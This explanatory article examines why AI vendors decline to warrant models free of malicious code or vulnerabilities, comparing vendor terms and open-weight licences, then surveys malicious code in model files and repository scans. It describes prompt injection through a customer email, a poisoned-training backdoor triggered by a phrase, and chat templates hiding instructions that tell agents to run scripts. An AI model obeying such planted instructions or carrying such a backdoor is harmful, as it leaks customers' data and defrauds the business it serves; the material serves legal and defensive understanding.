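# Security and malicious-code warranties for AI models: why vendors refuse to promise a model is free of vulnerabilities

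## What a malicious-code warranty promises

A malicious-code warranty, also called a no-virus warranty, is a contractual promise that a product contains no viruses, hidden means of access or other code designed to harm. Sellers of ordinary software often give one in some form. Companies that sell AI models, the systems behind chatbots and automated assistants, generally do not give one for the model itself, and their standard terms contain no promise that the model is free of security weaknesses. The reasons come from contract law and from how models are made.

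Suppose a retailer buys a model that reads customer emails, sorts complaints from orders, looks up each customer's record and drafts a reply. The retailer's lawyer asks for a clause in which the vendor promises that the product contains nothing harmful, and the vendor's lawyer deletes it.

### Warranties, and the terms that shrink them

A warranty is a contractual promise that something is true of a product, and the buyer has a remedy if it is false. In *CBS v. Ziff-Davis Publ. Co* (1990), the New York Court of Appeals quoted Judge Learned Hand's explanation that a warranty relieves the buyer of having to check the fact and amounts to "a promise to indemnify the promisee for any loss" if the fact is untrue.

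In that case CBS had agreed to pay $362.5 million for twelve magazines, and the seller had warranted their accounts. Before the deal closed, CBS's own review led it to think the accounts were wrong. The seller denied this, and they closed the deal with each side keeping whatever rights it had. The lower courts threw out CBS's warranty claim because CBS had not believed the accounts. The New York Court of Appeals reinstated it, holding that the question was whether CBS had bought the seller's promise, whatever CBS believed about the accounts. One judge dissented because CBS had chosen to trust its own investigation. On the majority's reasoning, a vendor that warranted its model against hidden behaviour could hardly escape liability just because the buyer suspected that nobody can check a model thoroughly. A written exception would protect the vendor. Sellers often attach a disclosure schedule,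 which lists the respects in which a warranty is untrue, and a seller is not liable for what it has listed there, as the law professor Contreras explains in *Representations, Warranties and Indemnification* (2022).

Care does not excuse the seller either. Scott's *In (Partial) Defense of Strict Liability in Contract* (2009) argues that contract liability is strict at its core. A party that breaks a promise is liable however careful it was, and the other party's carelessness before the breach does not reduce the claim. Scott grants that fault matters elsewhere in contract law, and that courts sometimes excuse a party from a risk the contract never allocated, but the purpose of a warranty is to allocate a risk. If the vendor of the email model warrants that it contains no hidden malicious behaviour, and a stranger has planted some without the vendor's knowledge, the vendor is in breach, even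 if it tested the model for months and the retailer never tested it.

Sellers focus on the wording around the promise, such as disclaimers and knowledge qualifiers. In a disclaimer, the seller states that it does not give certain warranties, often by supplying the product "as is". Sellers use disclaimers because the law can add warranties that the contract doesn't state, such as the American implied warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purposes. Contreras notes that the habit of printing disclaimers in capitals comes from a rule on sales of goods that requires such text to be conspicuous. A knowledge qualifier limits a promise to what the seller knows, with words such as "known" or "knowingly". It invites disputes because many people work for a company and they know different things. Contreras asks whether the knowledge of the engineers, the lawyers or the executive who signed counts,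 and whether the company must investigate before it can claim ignorance.

An exclusive remedy is the only thing the buyer gets if the promise proves false. *How to Improve Your Company's Form Software License Agreement*, a guide for software sellers by the law firm Koley Jessen, advises offering repair or replacement, then a refund, and stating that the buyer has no other remedy. A liability cap is the most a party must pay under the contract, often the previous twelve months' fees. An indemnity adds to the seller's obligations by requiring it to cover the buyer's losses from specified claims, typically claims by third parties.

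The November 2023 version of the standard contract that AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes for other companies' software sold through its online marketplace shows how these terms work together. Suppose the retailer pays $60,000 in advance for a year of an email product that runs on the seller's computers. After three months, it learns that the seller never did the malware scans it had promised. The seller has up to 30 days to fix this. If it fails, the retailer may cancel and get back $45,000 for the nine unused months, but it gets nothing else for the broken warranty. If the seller also broke its separate security obligations and a thief got customers' data, the seller must pay certain costs, such as the cost of notifying customers, and defend the retailer against their claims. It must do so only up to three times a year's fees, here $180,000, and a leak of a large retailer's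 customer records could cost far more.

### Three forms of the no-virus promise

Buyers would like an absolute promise that software contains no malicious code. VITA's *Illicit code*, part of a manual that Virginia's state technology agency writes for public buyers, suggests the wording "Supplier warrants that the licensed software contains no illicit code". If anyone finds such code, the supplier is automatically in default. Law Insider, a searchable collection of clauses from real contracts, has a similar absolute warranty, with samples that include statewide contracts from Washington. Public bodies can ask for this partly because they often write the contract themselves.

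Because the warranty is strict, an innocent seller can breach it too. Many programs contain a licence key that switches the software off when a subscription ends. *Back to Basics* (2011), a guide that two English lawyers wrote for the Society for Computers and Law, warns that a vendor can breach a warranty against disabling code just by shipping such a key. Contracts usually solve this with an express exception for legitimate keys, as the AWS contract does.

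A promise to make reasonable efforts to scan is weaker. Digital Guardian (2019), a data-security company, promised "commercially reasonable efforts to scan and remove any Malicious Code from the Software", with repair, replacement or a refund as the only remedy. Sellers under the AWS terms promise more. They must follow industry-standard practices, scan a product with up-to-date tools before release where scanning applies, and rescan hosted products regularly. Grass Valley, a broadcasting-technology company, promises less in a clause on Law Insider. It offers reasonable efforts to check for "the most commonly known Viruses", makes the customer solely responsible for scanning, and refuses to warrant that the software is free of viruses.

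Vendors prefer to promise that they will not knowingly insert malicious code. Acoustic, a marketing-software company, warrants that it "will not knowingly insert any such Malware" into its product or its customers' data, in a clause that appears in Law Insider's *Common use of No Malicious Code Clause in Contracts*. Acoustic also promises to apply preventive processes. Without that second promise, the customer would have no claim over a virus that an outsider inserted.

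According to *Stop the Virus*, a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis on negotiating these clauses, customers often open with the absolute promise and vendors with the knowing one, and the two sides often settle on commercially reasonable efforts to detect malware. English practice had moved the same way by 2011, when an SCL article found that negotiators often argued over how up to date the scanning software must be and seemed to accept that a complete guarantee against viruses was "unrealistic".

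According to Contreras, the customer argues that the vendor is better placed to scan its own software and to control the staff who can access it. The vendor answers that it is nearly impossible to tell exactly when a virus got in, and that the customer should be scanning everything anyway. The vendor will also want to limit the promise to the moment of delivery, which leaves the customer to prove that the infection came before installation. The customer's argument assumes that a vendor who scans its software will find any malicious code in it. That is often a fair assumption for a virus in an ordinary program, but for a model it is the main point in dispute.

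These promises differ in kind as well as in strength. Koley Jessen distinguishes a warranty, which guarantees a fact, from a covenant, which is a promise to do or not do something. Only the absolute promise guarantees a fact about the software. The other two concern the vendor's conduct, although contracts usually call them warranties. To enforce the absolute promise, the retailer needs to show that the product contained a virus. To enforce a scanning promise, it must show that the vendor scanned badly or not at all, and to enforce a promise against knowing insertion, it must show that somebody at the vendor knew about the virus. Both of these promises therefore require the retailer to prove fault, which contract law does not require for an ordinary warranty.

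Some warranties take a mixed form. In a clause on Law Insider, the telecoms-software company TOMIA warrants that, to the best of its knowledge after reasonable technical checks, its software contains no virus. If it does contain one, the customer's only remedy is fresh copies. That would do little for a retailer whose customer records had already leaked, so buyers' lawyers read the remedy as closely as the promise.

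### Malicious code and vulnerabilities

A warranty against malicious code, even an absolute one, does not promise that a product is secure. Salesforce's *Master Subscription Agreement* (2019), a standard contract for business software, defines malicious code as "code, files, scripts, agents or programs intended to do harm", including viruses and Trojan horses. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose, and most are honest mistakes.

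The email model can be vulnerable even if nobody has planted anything in it. Suppose a fraudster emails the retailer and includes an instruction to ignore the task and reply with the previous customer's address, and the model follows the instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection, in which an attacker gets a model to follow instructions by placing them in material it reads. Even a vendor that had given the strictest no-virus warranty would have a good argument that it had kept its promise in that case, because the product it sold contained no planted code.

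Some definitions don't depend on intent. The sample clause in Contreras extends to disruptive code that "may or is intended to" cause damage or allow unauthorised access, so a buyer could argue that it covers a serious enough mistake. Virginia's definition of illicit code, in the VITA wording, includes "anything not required to perform the functions that the customer contracts for". A general-purpose model bought to sort emails can also write sonnets and computer programs. If a court read the definition literally and treated learned abilities as code, almost any such model would breach the warranty from the first day.

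Promises about vulnerabilities have been harder to get, even for ordinary software. In its older warranty terms, Cisco, the network-equipment maker, would not warrant that its software was "free of vulnerability to intrusion or attack" because people keep developing new techniques for attacking networks. In another warranty document, Cisco made the same refusal and also said it did not promise to correct every error.

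It is harder to promise that a program has no vulnerabilities than that it had no virus on the day of delivery, partly because vulnerability depends on what attackers work out later and on what the buyer connects the program to. The presence of a virus at delivery is a fixed fact, even if nobody finds it for a while. Mistakes are also normal in software of any size. Koley Jessen tells sellers that software by its nature needs fixes, and advises them to limit even the basic warranty that it works as documented to no more than a year, and typically to two to three months.

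Buyers who want a promise about vulnerabilities therefore tend to accept one limited to "known" problems. VITA's *IT warranties* lists separate promises of no known defects and no known computer virus, which are weaker than the agency's wording on illicit code. In a 2017 checklist for marketplace sellers, AWS required that a product not contain "any known vulnerabilities, malware or viruses", but this was a condition of listing, not a promise to the buyer. By 2023 sellers on the standard AWS terms did promise buyers to scan for security vulnerabilities as well as malware, which is still weaker than promising that there are none. These are only a few contracts, not a survey, but they all fit the same pattern.

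### Weights, training and delivery

A model consists of weights and ordinary software. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model responds. The software loads the weights and passes text in and out.

A model's weights are numbers set by training, not written by hand. The developer's computers go through an enormous quantity of text, guess the next word at each point, compare the guess with the real word, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the next guess. They repeat this until the guesses are good. Fine-tuning is shorter, additional training on narrower material. The vendor uses it to make the model follow instructions, and the retailer might do it again with its own old emails. The finished model can tell a complaint from an order, but an engineer cannot open a file and find the rule it uses, as she could with an ordinary mail filter.

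Vendors deliver models in two ways. A hosted model stays on the vendor's or a cloud provider's computers, and the retailer sends it emails over a network and gets drafts back. With an open-weight model, anyone with permission can download the weights and run them, so the retailer would keep the files on its own machines.

The usual clauses fit neither arrangement well. A promise about the software "at the time of delivery" has no obvious date when the model stays on the vendor's computers and the vendor can replace it next month. An open-weight model has a clear moment of delivery, but the retailer may then fine-tune it. Sellers commonly exclude liability for changes they did not make, as those on the AWS terms do, so fine-tuning could void whatever warranty the retailer had.

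### Files, learned behaviour and output

If the retailer did obtain a promise that the model was free of malicious code, the promise could cover the model's files, the behaviour learned in its weights, or the text and code it writes.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model receives files, which can contain programs that run when the files are opened. Older malicious-code clauses and scanning both suit this familiar risk well. A customer of a hosted model receives no such files and depends on the vendor to keep malicious code off the vendor's own computers.

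Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not intend. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input, called a trigger. In older software clauses, "back door" means a concealed way into a computer system, which a poisoned model need not contain. For example, somebody could poison the retailer's model so that it approves any refund request containing a certain odd phrase but handles every other email correctly.

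The retailer and the vendor would disagree about whether this is malicious code. The retailer would point out that the Salesforce definition includes files as well as code, that weights come in files, and that the poisoner intended harm. The vendor would answer that a list of numbers is not a program, and that it intended no harm itself. The drafters had viruses and worms in mind and did not settle the point. A scanning promise is easier for the vendor to keep, because virus scanners look for harmful programs, and a backdoor of this sort is spread through the same numbers that let the model read English. The vendor could keep its promise by running the scan and finding nothing, and the refunds would still go out.

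The model's output can also be a security risk. The model might put a fraudulent link in a reply to a customer, or write a program with a security hole when a member of staff asks for help tidying the order database. None of this output existed when the retailer signed the contract, and some of it depends on what the staff ask for. The closest equivalent in ordinary contracts is the warranty for services, in which a supplier promises to work "in a professional and workmanlike manner". Contreras calls that wording notoriously imprecise, and courts have so far applied it to the work of people.

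## What model vendors' terms say

None of the vendors discussed here warrants in its standard terms that its model is free of malicious code, but they differ in what they promise instead. The standard terms apply unless the buyer and vendor sign something different. OpenAI, Anthropic and the big cloud companies publish such terms for hosted models, and an open-weight model comes with a licence.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

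OpenAI sells its models to businesses under its *Services Agreement*. The current version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms and found the same date on the agreement in August. OpenAI's one warranty about the services is that they "will conform in all material respects with the Documentation" while the contract runs and the customer complies with it. Otherwise OpenAI supplies the services "as is" and does not promise to correct defects. The same warranty sentence appears in the May 2025 version and in the version for US government buyers, which the federal purchasing agency approved on 30 April 2026.

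The value of this warranty depends on what OpenAI has written about its models, because the documentation is whatever OpenAI gives the customer or publishes. If OpenAI had written that the model never follows instructions it finds inside an email, the fraudster who got the retailer's model to send him another customer's address would have exposed a breach. If OpenAI had instead warned that such attacks sometimes work, the model would still conform to the documentation when one succeeded. A hidden backdoor would breach the warranty only if its behaviour contradicted a sentence in the documentation, and there may be no such sentence.

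The agreement also defines "Customer Content" as both what the customer sends in and what the model sends back, and OpenAI accepts no liability for that content, including for security failures it causes. If the model writes a fraudulent link into a reply, the link counts as the retailer's content. OpenAI's "agentic" features carry out tasks for the user, and its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make the customer responsible for the actions these features take and for setting limits on those actions. A retailer that used such a feature to issue refunds would be responsible for any refunds that a planted phrase triggered.

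OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which the *Services Agreement* replaced, expressly disclaimed any warranty that use of the services would be "uninterrupted, error free, or secure". The newer versions leave that phrase out, but buyers gain little because OpenAI still disclaims every warranty it does not expressly give.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warrants less. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, each side warrants that it has authority to enter the contract and that doing so will not break its own corporate rules. The customer promises more than Anthropic does, because it also warrants that it has the rights to whatever it submits. Anthropic supplies its services and their outputs "as is" and "as available", and disclaims any warranty that they are accurate, complete or error-free. If a Claude model behaved nothing like its published description, the retailer would have no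 express warranty to rely on.

The version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for US government buyers adds two warranties. Anthropic warrants that it developed the services, and intends them to operate, in accordance with their model cards, which describe a model and its limits. It also warrants that the overall security of the services will not materially decrease during the order. These are the closest either company comes to a promise about the model itself, but both leave gaps. The first covers how Anthropic built the model and what it intends, so a behaviour that nobody intended might not breach it. The second compares the service with its own earlier state, so a backdoor present on the first day would not count as a decrease. The extra warranties show that Anthropic will go beyond its standard terms, at least for a buyer as large as the US government.

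### Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell models through their cloud platforms, under terms that also cover storage, databases and other computing services. AWS (2026) has the most explicit terms. In its customer agreement, last updated on 1 June, AWS disclaims any warranty that its services, or other companies' content on them, will be "free of harmful components", or that content will be secure. The phrase "harmful components" is broad enough to cover a virus in a program and probably a backdoor in a model.

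The AWS clause covers databases as well as models. OpenAI similarly applies its service disclaimers to the ordinary software that customers install on their own machines, which it treats as part of its services. Both companies therefore withhold the familiar no-virus warranty even for ordinary code, which they could scan, so the difficulty of checking a model cannot fully explain the missing warranty. Part of the explanation must be habit among companies that sell cloud services to very many customers on one contract. Before ChatGPT existed, Google (2019) already made no warranties to US government buyers beyond those it expressly gave, and it specifically excluded any promise of error-free use. According to ConductAtlas, Google Cloud's more recent terms disclaim all warranties as far as the law permits.

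In a clause on Law Insider, Microsoft warrants that each online service will perform in accordance with its service level agreement, which typically sets how much of the time a service must be available. The customer's only remedies are the ones in that agreement. A model that is always available could meet this standard even if it approves fraudulent refunds.

Preview and beta products come with the weakest terms. In a copy of its cloud agreement, Microsoft supplies previews "as-is" and "with all faults" and excludes them from its limited warranties. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services and warns that they have not gone through the same security measures and audits as its other services. AI companies often release new features as previews first, so a retailer that wants the latest model may have to give up even the documentation warranty for a while.

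### Open-weight licences

Most open-weight models are free to download, and the user accepts the licence by using the files. Apache 2.0 and MIT are common choices, both written for ordinary software many years before today's AI models. The French company Mistral released its first model under Apache 2.0 in 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under MIT in 2025.

Under both licences, the developer supplies the work "as is", without warranties of any kind. The MIT licence also rules out liability for any claim or damages. Apache 2.0 rules out damages except where the law requires them or the developer has agreed to them in writing, and it makes users solely responsible for deciding whether the work is appropriate for them. A retailer that downloaded a poisoned model under either licence would have no warranty claim against the developer.

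Apache 2.0 also lets anyone who redistributes the work charge for a warranty, an indemnity or support, but the redistributor must act only on its own behalf and must protect the work's other contributors from any resulting claims. A hosting company could therefore run Mistral's free model for the retailer and sell a warranty that it contains no malicious code. If the warranty proved false, the retailer could sue the hosting company, which would also have to cover Mistral against any claim that resulted from the warranty. MIT has no such clause, but it doesn't stop a distributor from making the same offer. The practical obstacle is that the hosting company would be giving a strict promise about weights it did not train, probably without having seen the training data.

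Meta wrote its own licence for its Llama models. The Llama 4 version, from April 2025, lists trained weights among the materials it covers, so a user cannot argue that its disclaimer applies to software but not to weights. The disclaimer also covers the model's output. Users must indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the model. If a shopper sued Meta because the retailer's copy of Llama had leaked her address, the retailer would have to cover Meta's losses.

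### The terms side by side

The table compares the contracts and licences. It includes the AWS marketplace contract as an example of what sellers of ordinary software promise.

| Terms | Malicious-code warranty | Security commitment | Vendor's indemnity | Liability cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Services Agreement* | None | A published list of security measures | Intellectual property claims over the services and their output | Previous 12 months' fees, except for indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct |
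| Anthropic, standard terms | None | Reasonable care with customers' content | Intellectual property claims over paid use, training data and output | Previous 12 months' fees, except for indemnities |
| Anthropic, US government terms | None | As above, and overall security will not materially decrease | As above | As above, with further exceptions such as fraud |
| AWS, customer agreement | None, and an express disclaimer | Reasonable measures to help customers secure their content | Intellectual property claims over the services | Previous 12 months' fees for the service at fault, except for indemnities |
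| AWS, marketplace contract for other sellers | No "time bombs" in installed products, and scanning for malware | Separate security terms for hosted products | Includes some claims after a data breach | Three times a year's fees for those claims |
| Apache 2.0 | None | None | None | No damages unless the law or a written agreement requires them |
| MIT | None | None | None | No liability |
| Meta, Llama 4 licence | None | None | None, and the user indemnifies Meta | No lost profits or indirect losses |

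Only the marketplace contract contains a malicious-code warranty. Besides the duty to scan, AWS requires sellers to warrant that a product installed on the buyer's machines contains no automatic shut-down, lockout, "time bomb" or similar mechanism that could interfere with the buyer's rights. The warranty is not limited to mechanisms the seller knows about. It covers "the Product", so a company selling a model under this contract would apparently be giving the warranty for the model as well as the software around it. A backdoor that made the model stop working on a certain date might then breach the warranty, although the seller would argue that the clause is about software locks. A backdoor that approved refunds would probably fall outside the clause, because it would not stop the buyer using the product. The contract applies only to products that a seller expressly offers under it, and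 model sellers can use their own terms instead.

How much a customer can recover depends on the vendor. Suppose a retailer pays $60,000 a year for its email model and $500,000 a year for other services from the same vendor. The vendor fails to meet its security commitment, and a thief copies the retailer's emails. The retailer spends $40,000 on investigating and on warning customers, and loses $300,000 in profits as shoppers go elsewhere. Assume that the $40,000 counts as a direct loss. Anthropic and AWS exclude lost profits, so the retailer could recover at most $40,000 from either. OpenAI lifts that exclusion when it has broken its security commitment, but still caps its liability at the total the customer paid it in the previous year. Here that cap would be $560,000, so the retailer could claim the whole $340,000. If the retailer bought only the model, the cap would be $60,000 and most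 of the lost profits would go uncompensated. AWS bases its cap only on the fees for the service at fault, so the other $500,000 would not raise it.

These figures assume that the retailer can show a breach of the security commitment. A backdoor in the weights may not breach any promise, and the cap matters only if the retailer has a valid claim. If OpenAI had planted the backdoor deliberately, the cap would not apply, but the retailer would still need legal grounds for a claim. All of these disclaimers and caps also apply only as far as the law allows, which in some places is less than their wording suggests.

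The vendors' indemnities cover intellectual property claims, a risk that vendors can estimate more easily. If the retailer's model copied a poet's verses into a reply and she sued, OpenAI or Anthropic would generally defend the retailer, with no cap on the cost. Neither indemnity would apply if the model sent a shopper's address to a fraudster and the shopper sued. The copyright promises also have conditions. OpenAI withdraws its protection for output if the customer disabled its safety features or combined the output with another company's product. Similarly, according to SAMexpert, which covers Microsoft's licensing, customers who connect an outside model to Microsoft's Copilot Studio tool lose protection for that model's output unless the model runs on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and meets the conditions there.

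Customers may also have to indemnify vendors. Under the May 2025 version, a customer must indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the customer's content, which includes the model's output. The cap does not limit this duty. If the shopper whose address leaked sued OpenAI directly, OpenAI could ask the retailer to pay. The version for US government buyers leaves this duty out. AWS asks its customers for a broader indemnity, covering third-party claims concerning any use they make of its services.

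### What OpenAI requires of other companies

Outside developers can connect their own programs, which OpenAI calls apps, to ChatGPT. An app might, for example, let a user book a table through a restaurant's website. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) say that an app must not "include any malware, viruses, surveillance, or other malicious programs or code". The developer also warrants that its app complies with the terms, and so gives an absolute warranty that the app contains no viruses. OpenAI gives its own customers no such warranty for its models or software.

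The same list bans any app that poses a security vulnerability to users, OpenAI or anyone else. Together with the developer's warranty, this amounts to a promise that the app has no vulnerabilities, which Cisco would not give for its own products. The developer must indemnify OpenAI against claims arising from the app, with no stated limit, while the terms cap OpenAI's liability to the developer at $100.

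The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI. An app is usually an ordinary program, and its developer can read every line of code it wrote. OpenAI also needs a clear rule that lets it remove harmful apps quickly. xAI, which makes the Grok models, similarly forbids its customers to propagate viruses or other malware. But a strict promise about an app does not directly protect the app's users, because the developer makes that promise to OpenAI. OpenAI tells its customers that it does not develop or verify third-party apps and that customers use these apps at their own risk. If a malicious app harmed the retailer, the retailer would have to rely on whatever terms the app's developer had offered it.

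OpenAI makes milder demands when it is the buyer. Its *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) require suppliers to review their code, scan regularly for vulnerabilities and, if they provide an online service, arrange a yearly penetration test, in which outside testers try to break in. Suppliers must fix serious vulnerabilities that affect OpenAI's data within 60 days of discovery, or explain what other protection they have in place. These duties concern the supplier's conduct, and a 60-day repair deadline makes sense only if both sides expect vulnerabilities to turn up. OpenAI may inspect a supplier's records to check compliance until a year after the contract ends. OpenAI's own customers can ask once a year for a copy of its latest audit report.

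### Securing a service and warranting a model

OpenAI's customer agreement refers to a list of security measures under thirteen headings, none of which deals with poisoned training data, hidden behaviour in the weights or prompt injection. In that list, OpenAI (2024) promises to cancel departing employees' access promptly, encrypt stored data, run anti-malware tools across its systems and have the services penetration-tested at least once a year. It also promises yearly outside audits and round-the-clock guards.

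AWS promises reasonable measures to help customers secure their content "without limiting" its disclaimers, so the promise does not weaken its refusal to warrant that the services contain nothing harmful. OpenAI can change its list of security measures. If a change materially weakens security as a whole, the customer may cancel, but under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's terms, only within five business days of the change, whether or not the customer noticed it. US government buyers have five business days from when they learn of the change.

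Three incidents show what these commitments cover. In the first, a thief uses a former employee's password, which OpenAI should have cancelled, to log in and copy the retailer's emails. OpenAI has broken a specific promise, so the retailer can claim its losses up to the cap.

In the second case, the model follows a prompt injection in an email. Nobody has broken into OpenAI's computers, and the passwords, firewalls and encryption all worked. The retailer could point out that OpenAI promises a programme for promptly fixing vulnerabilities that affect its services, and argue that a model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions is one of them. OpenAI could answer that it promised only to run such a programme, which it does, and not to fix every weakness. Apart from this argument, the retailer would have only the documentation warranty.

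In the third case, someone placed poisoned text on a website before OpenAI collected its training data, and the finished model has the refund backdoor. Access controls make it harder for an intruder to add a backdoor by altering the finished weights, but this one entered through training. OpenAI could therefore keep every promise on its list and still supply a model with the backdoor.

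## Executable code inside model files

Some attackers put an ordinary malicious program among the files people download with a model, an older method than attacking through its training data. This mainly endangers people who run open-weight models themselves.

### What happens when a model loads

To run an open-weight model, the retailer's engineer downloads a folder of files, often from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The biggest files hold the weights, and smaller ones describe the model's structure and how to prepare text for it. The engineer then runs a short program in Python, the main programming language for AI work, which calls a loading library such as PyTorch. The library reads the files and rebuilds the model in memory.

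Malicious code can run during the rebuilding step. Python has its own format for saving data, called pickle, which can store almost anything a program holds in memory by saving instructions for rebuilding it. A pickle file is therefore a small program, as *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains, and Python carries out its instructions one by one while opening the file. Most of the instructions are routine, such as making a list and putting a number in it, but others fetch a function from the software on the computer and call it. That function might be the one that arranges the weights into tables, but a malicious file can call one that runs commands on the machine before the retailer has sent the model a single email. Pickle works this way by design, and researchers have warned about it since 2011.

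Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file holds the weights and a description of their layout. The loader copies the numbers into memory and never calls a function named in the file, so an attacker has nowhere to put an instruction. Independent security audits have examined the format, and Kellas and colleagues regard it as secure. GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers, also stores data in a fixed layout but has more room for other material. Some formats carry code on purpose. According to the software-security company JFrog (2025), models built with Google's TensorFlow library can include custom Python steps that run either when the model loads or when it makes a prediction.

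Pickle is declining but still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories, or model folders, that had at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The later figure leaves out older models that people still download, so the fall is probably less steep than it looks. Some of the recent pickle files came from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so a well-known publisher's name does not mean that a file holds only numbers.

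PyTorch reduces the danger with a restricted loader, the default since version 2.6, which lets a pickle file call only a short list of approved functions. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% contained a model that needed functions outside the list. Some libraries switch the restriction off so that such models will load.

### Scripts and chat templates

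Some models need code that the standard libraries lack, so their publishers put Python scripts in the repository. Loading libraries usually run these scripts only if the user switches on an option called "trust remote code". An engineer who switches it on runs the publisher's code, whether the weights are stored in pickle or safetensors.

In November 2026, JFrog found a fake language model whose scripts stole credentials from anyone who loaded it with this option on, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hours later, the same account published a model with no weights, which drew no warning from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Hugging Face had already closed a similar route in July 2025 by stopping its dataset-loading library from running scripts supplied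 with the data, according to trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*.

The chat template supplied with a model is also code. It is a program that arranges a conversation into the exact text the model reads. It often runs in a restricted environment where it cannot access the rest of the computer, but it can still add text that the user never sees and that the model will treat as part of the conversation.

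Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes five models whose publishers had hidden instructions in the chat template. In two of them, the instructions told the model to open each answer with a command for the user to run, which would have started a malicious program stored in the unused end of the model file. In the other three, they told AI agents that had permission to run commands to fetch and run a script. Neither method required changing the weights. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), loading the files did no harm because the attack needed a user who copied the command or an agent that obeyed it. The safetensors format would have blocked the stored program, because its loader rejects a file with anything extra at the end. But safetensors models keep the same kind of template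 in a separate file, which could still carry hidden instructions.

A buyer's lawyer would have an easier time with these cases than with a poisoned set of weights. The template or script is plainly code, and someone wrote it to do harm, so it fits the usual definitions of malicious code.

### Flaws in the software that loads and serves models

Loading and serving software also has vulnerabilities, and some of them bypass protections that careful users rely on. A recent example is Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, which people downloaded more than 8.1 million times in July 2026. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) reports three serious flaws that let a repository run its own code even when the user had left "trust remote code" off. The library checked for unapproved code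 and then fetched the files again, so code could arrive after the check. Version 0.38.0 fixed the flaws in May 2026, about three months before the researchers published their analysis.

In June 2026, CSO Online (2026) reported a high-severity flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for testing and running models, that let attackers compromise the systems using it. *4M Models Scanned*, a report by the model-scanning company Protect AI, describes an earlier flaw in Keras, a library for building models, that allowed custom parts of a model to run code despite the library's security features. JFrog (2026) reviewed 28 prominent flaws from 2025 that the US government's vulnerability database had rated critical, and thought only the Keras flaw deserved the rating. JFrog also found more than 20 critical flaws that year in MCP servers, the programs that connect AI assistants to databases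 and other tools.

All of these are vulnerabilities of the kind Cisco refuses to warrant against. They are mistakes in software that the model's vendor may not have written. Exploiting the Diffusers flaws also required a specially crafted repository. A vendor whose own repository contained no harmful code could therefore have complied with a malicious-code warranty even while its customers were running a library with a serious vulnerability.

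### What scans of public repositories have found

Several companies and research groups have searched Hugging Face for malicious models. Their totals differ widely because they looked for different things, and most flagged models are harmless.

| Scan | Examined | Flagged as risky | Found to be malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study reported by trackr.live | 705,000 models | Not reported | 91 |
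| ModelTracer, a research scanner | 12,793 models | Not reported | 14 |
| Protect AI, to April 2025 | 4.47 million model versions | 51,700 models | Not reported |
| JFrog, during 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | 495 |
| Qin and colleagues, 2026 | 8,859 pickle files with Hugging Face labels | 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe" | None of the 21 |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 3,273,389 repositories | Not reported | 5 |

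The ModelTracer figures come from *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026), which also gives the first study's total as 760,000 models. On either total, that study found about one malicious model in 8,000. ModelTracer's rate was about one in 900, in a much smaller sample. Hugging Face gained 1.4 million models in 2025, so JFrog's 495 would be roughly one for every 2,800 if most of them were new that year.

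Düzgün's scan looked for poisoned chat templates and data hidden in GGUF files, so its smaller total of five models is little reassurance about pickle. Hugging Face had counted 2,428 downloads of the five models, which may include repeat downloads by the same person.

Some confirmed cases may not be the work of criminals. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that many models in one early batch of flagged files seem to have come from KREONET, a South Korean research network, and may have been security researchers' experiments. Malicious models are also rare compared with malicious packages of ordinary code. JFrog counted 171,592 such packages in 2025 on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript code.

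Even a few malicious packages can do a lot of damage. JFrog points to an npm attack in which eight packages leaked 83,000 passwords and other secrets. A single fake model can also spread widely. In May 2026, a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal details from text, reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with a password-stealing program attached. It had about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, although the attackers may have inflated the figure, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026).

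### Why scanners raise false alarms and miss files

Hugging Face runs several scanners on the files it hosts, and in October 2025 it added results from VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. Most scanners built for pickle read the file without running it, list the functions it would call, and compare them with a list of dangerous or approved ones. But harmless and malicious files can call the same function. For example, one common Python function looks up part of a program by name. An image-recognition model may use it to find one of its own components, and an attacker to reach the function that runs commands.

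JFrog examined every model that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" after pickle scanning and judged more than 96% of them harmless. JFrog sells a competing scanner, but Qin and colleagues later found the same thing when they inspected the 21 "unsafe" files in their sample by hand. Protect AI flags any file that can run code, whatever the code does, so its total of 51,700 flagged models is not a count of attacks.

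Qin and colleagues also measured how often scanners miss malicious files, using 959 harmless pickle-based files and 92 malicious ones. The results depend on how one counts files that a scanner could not open.

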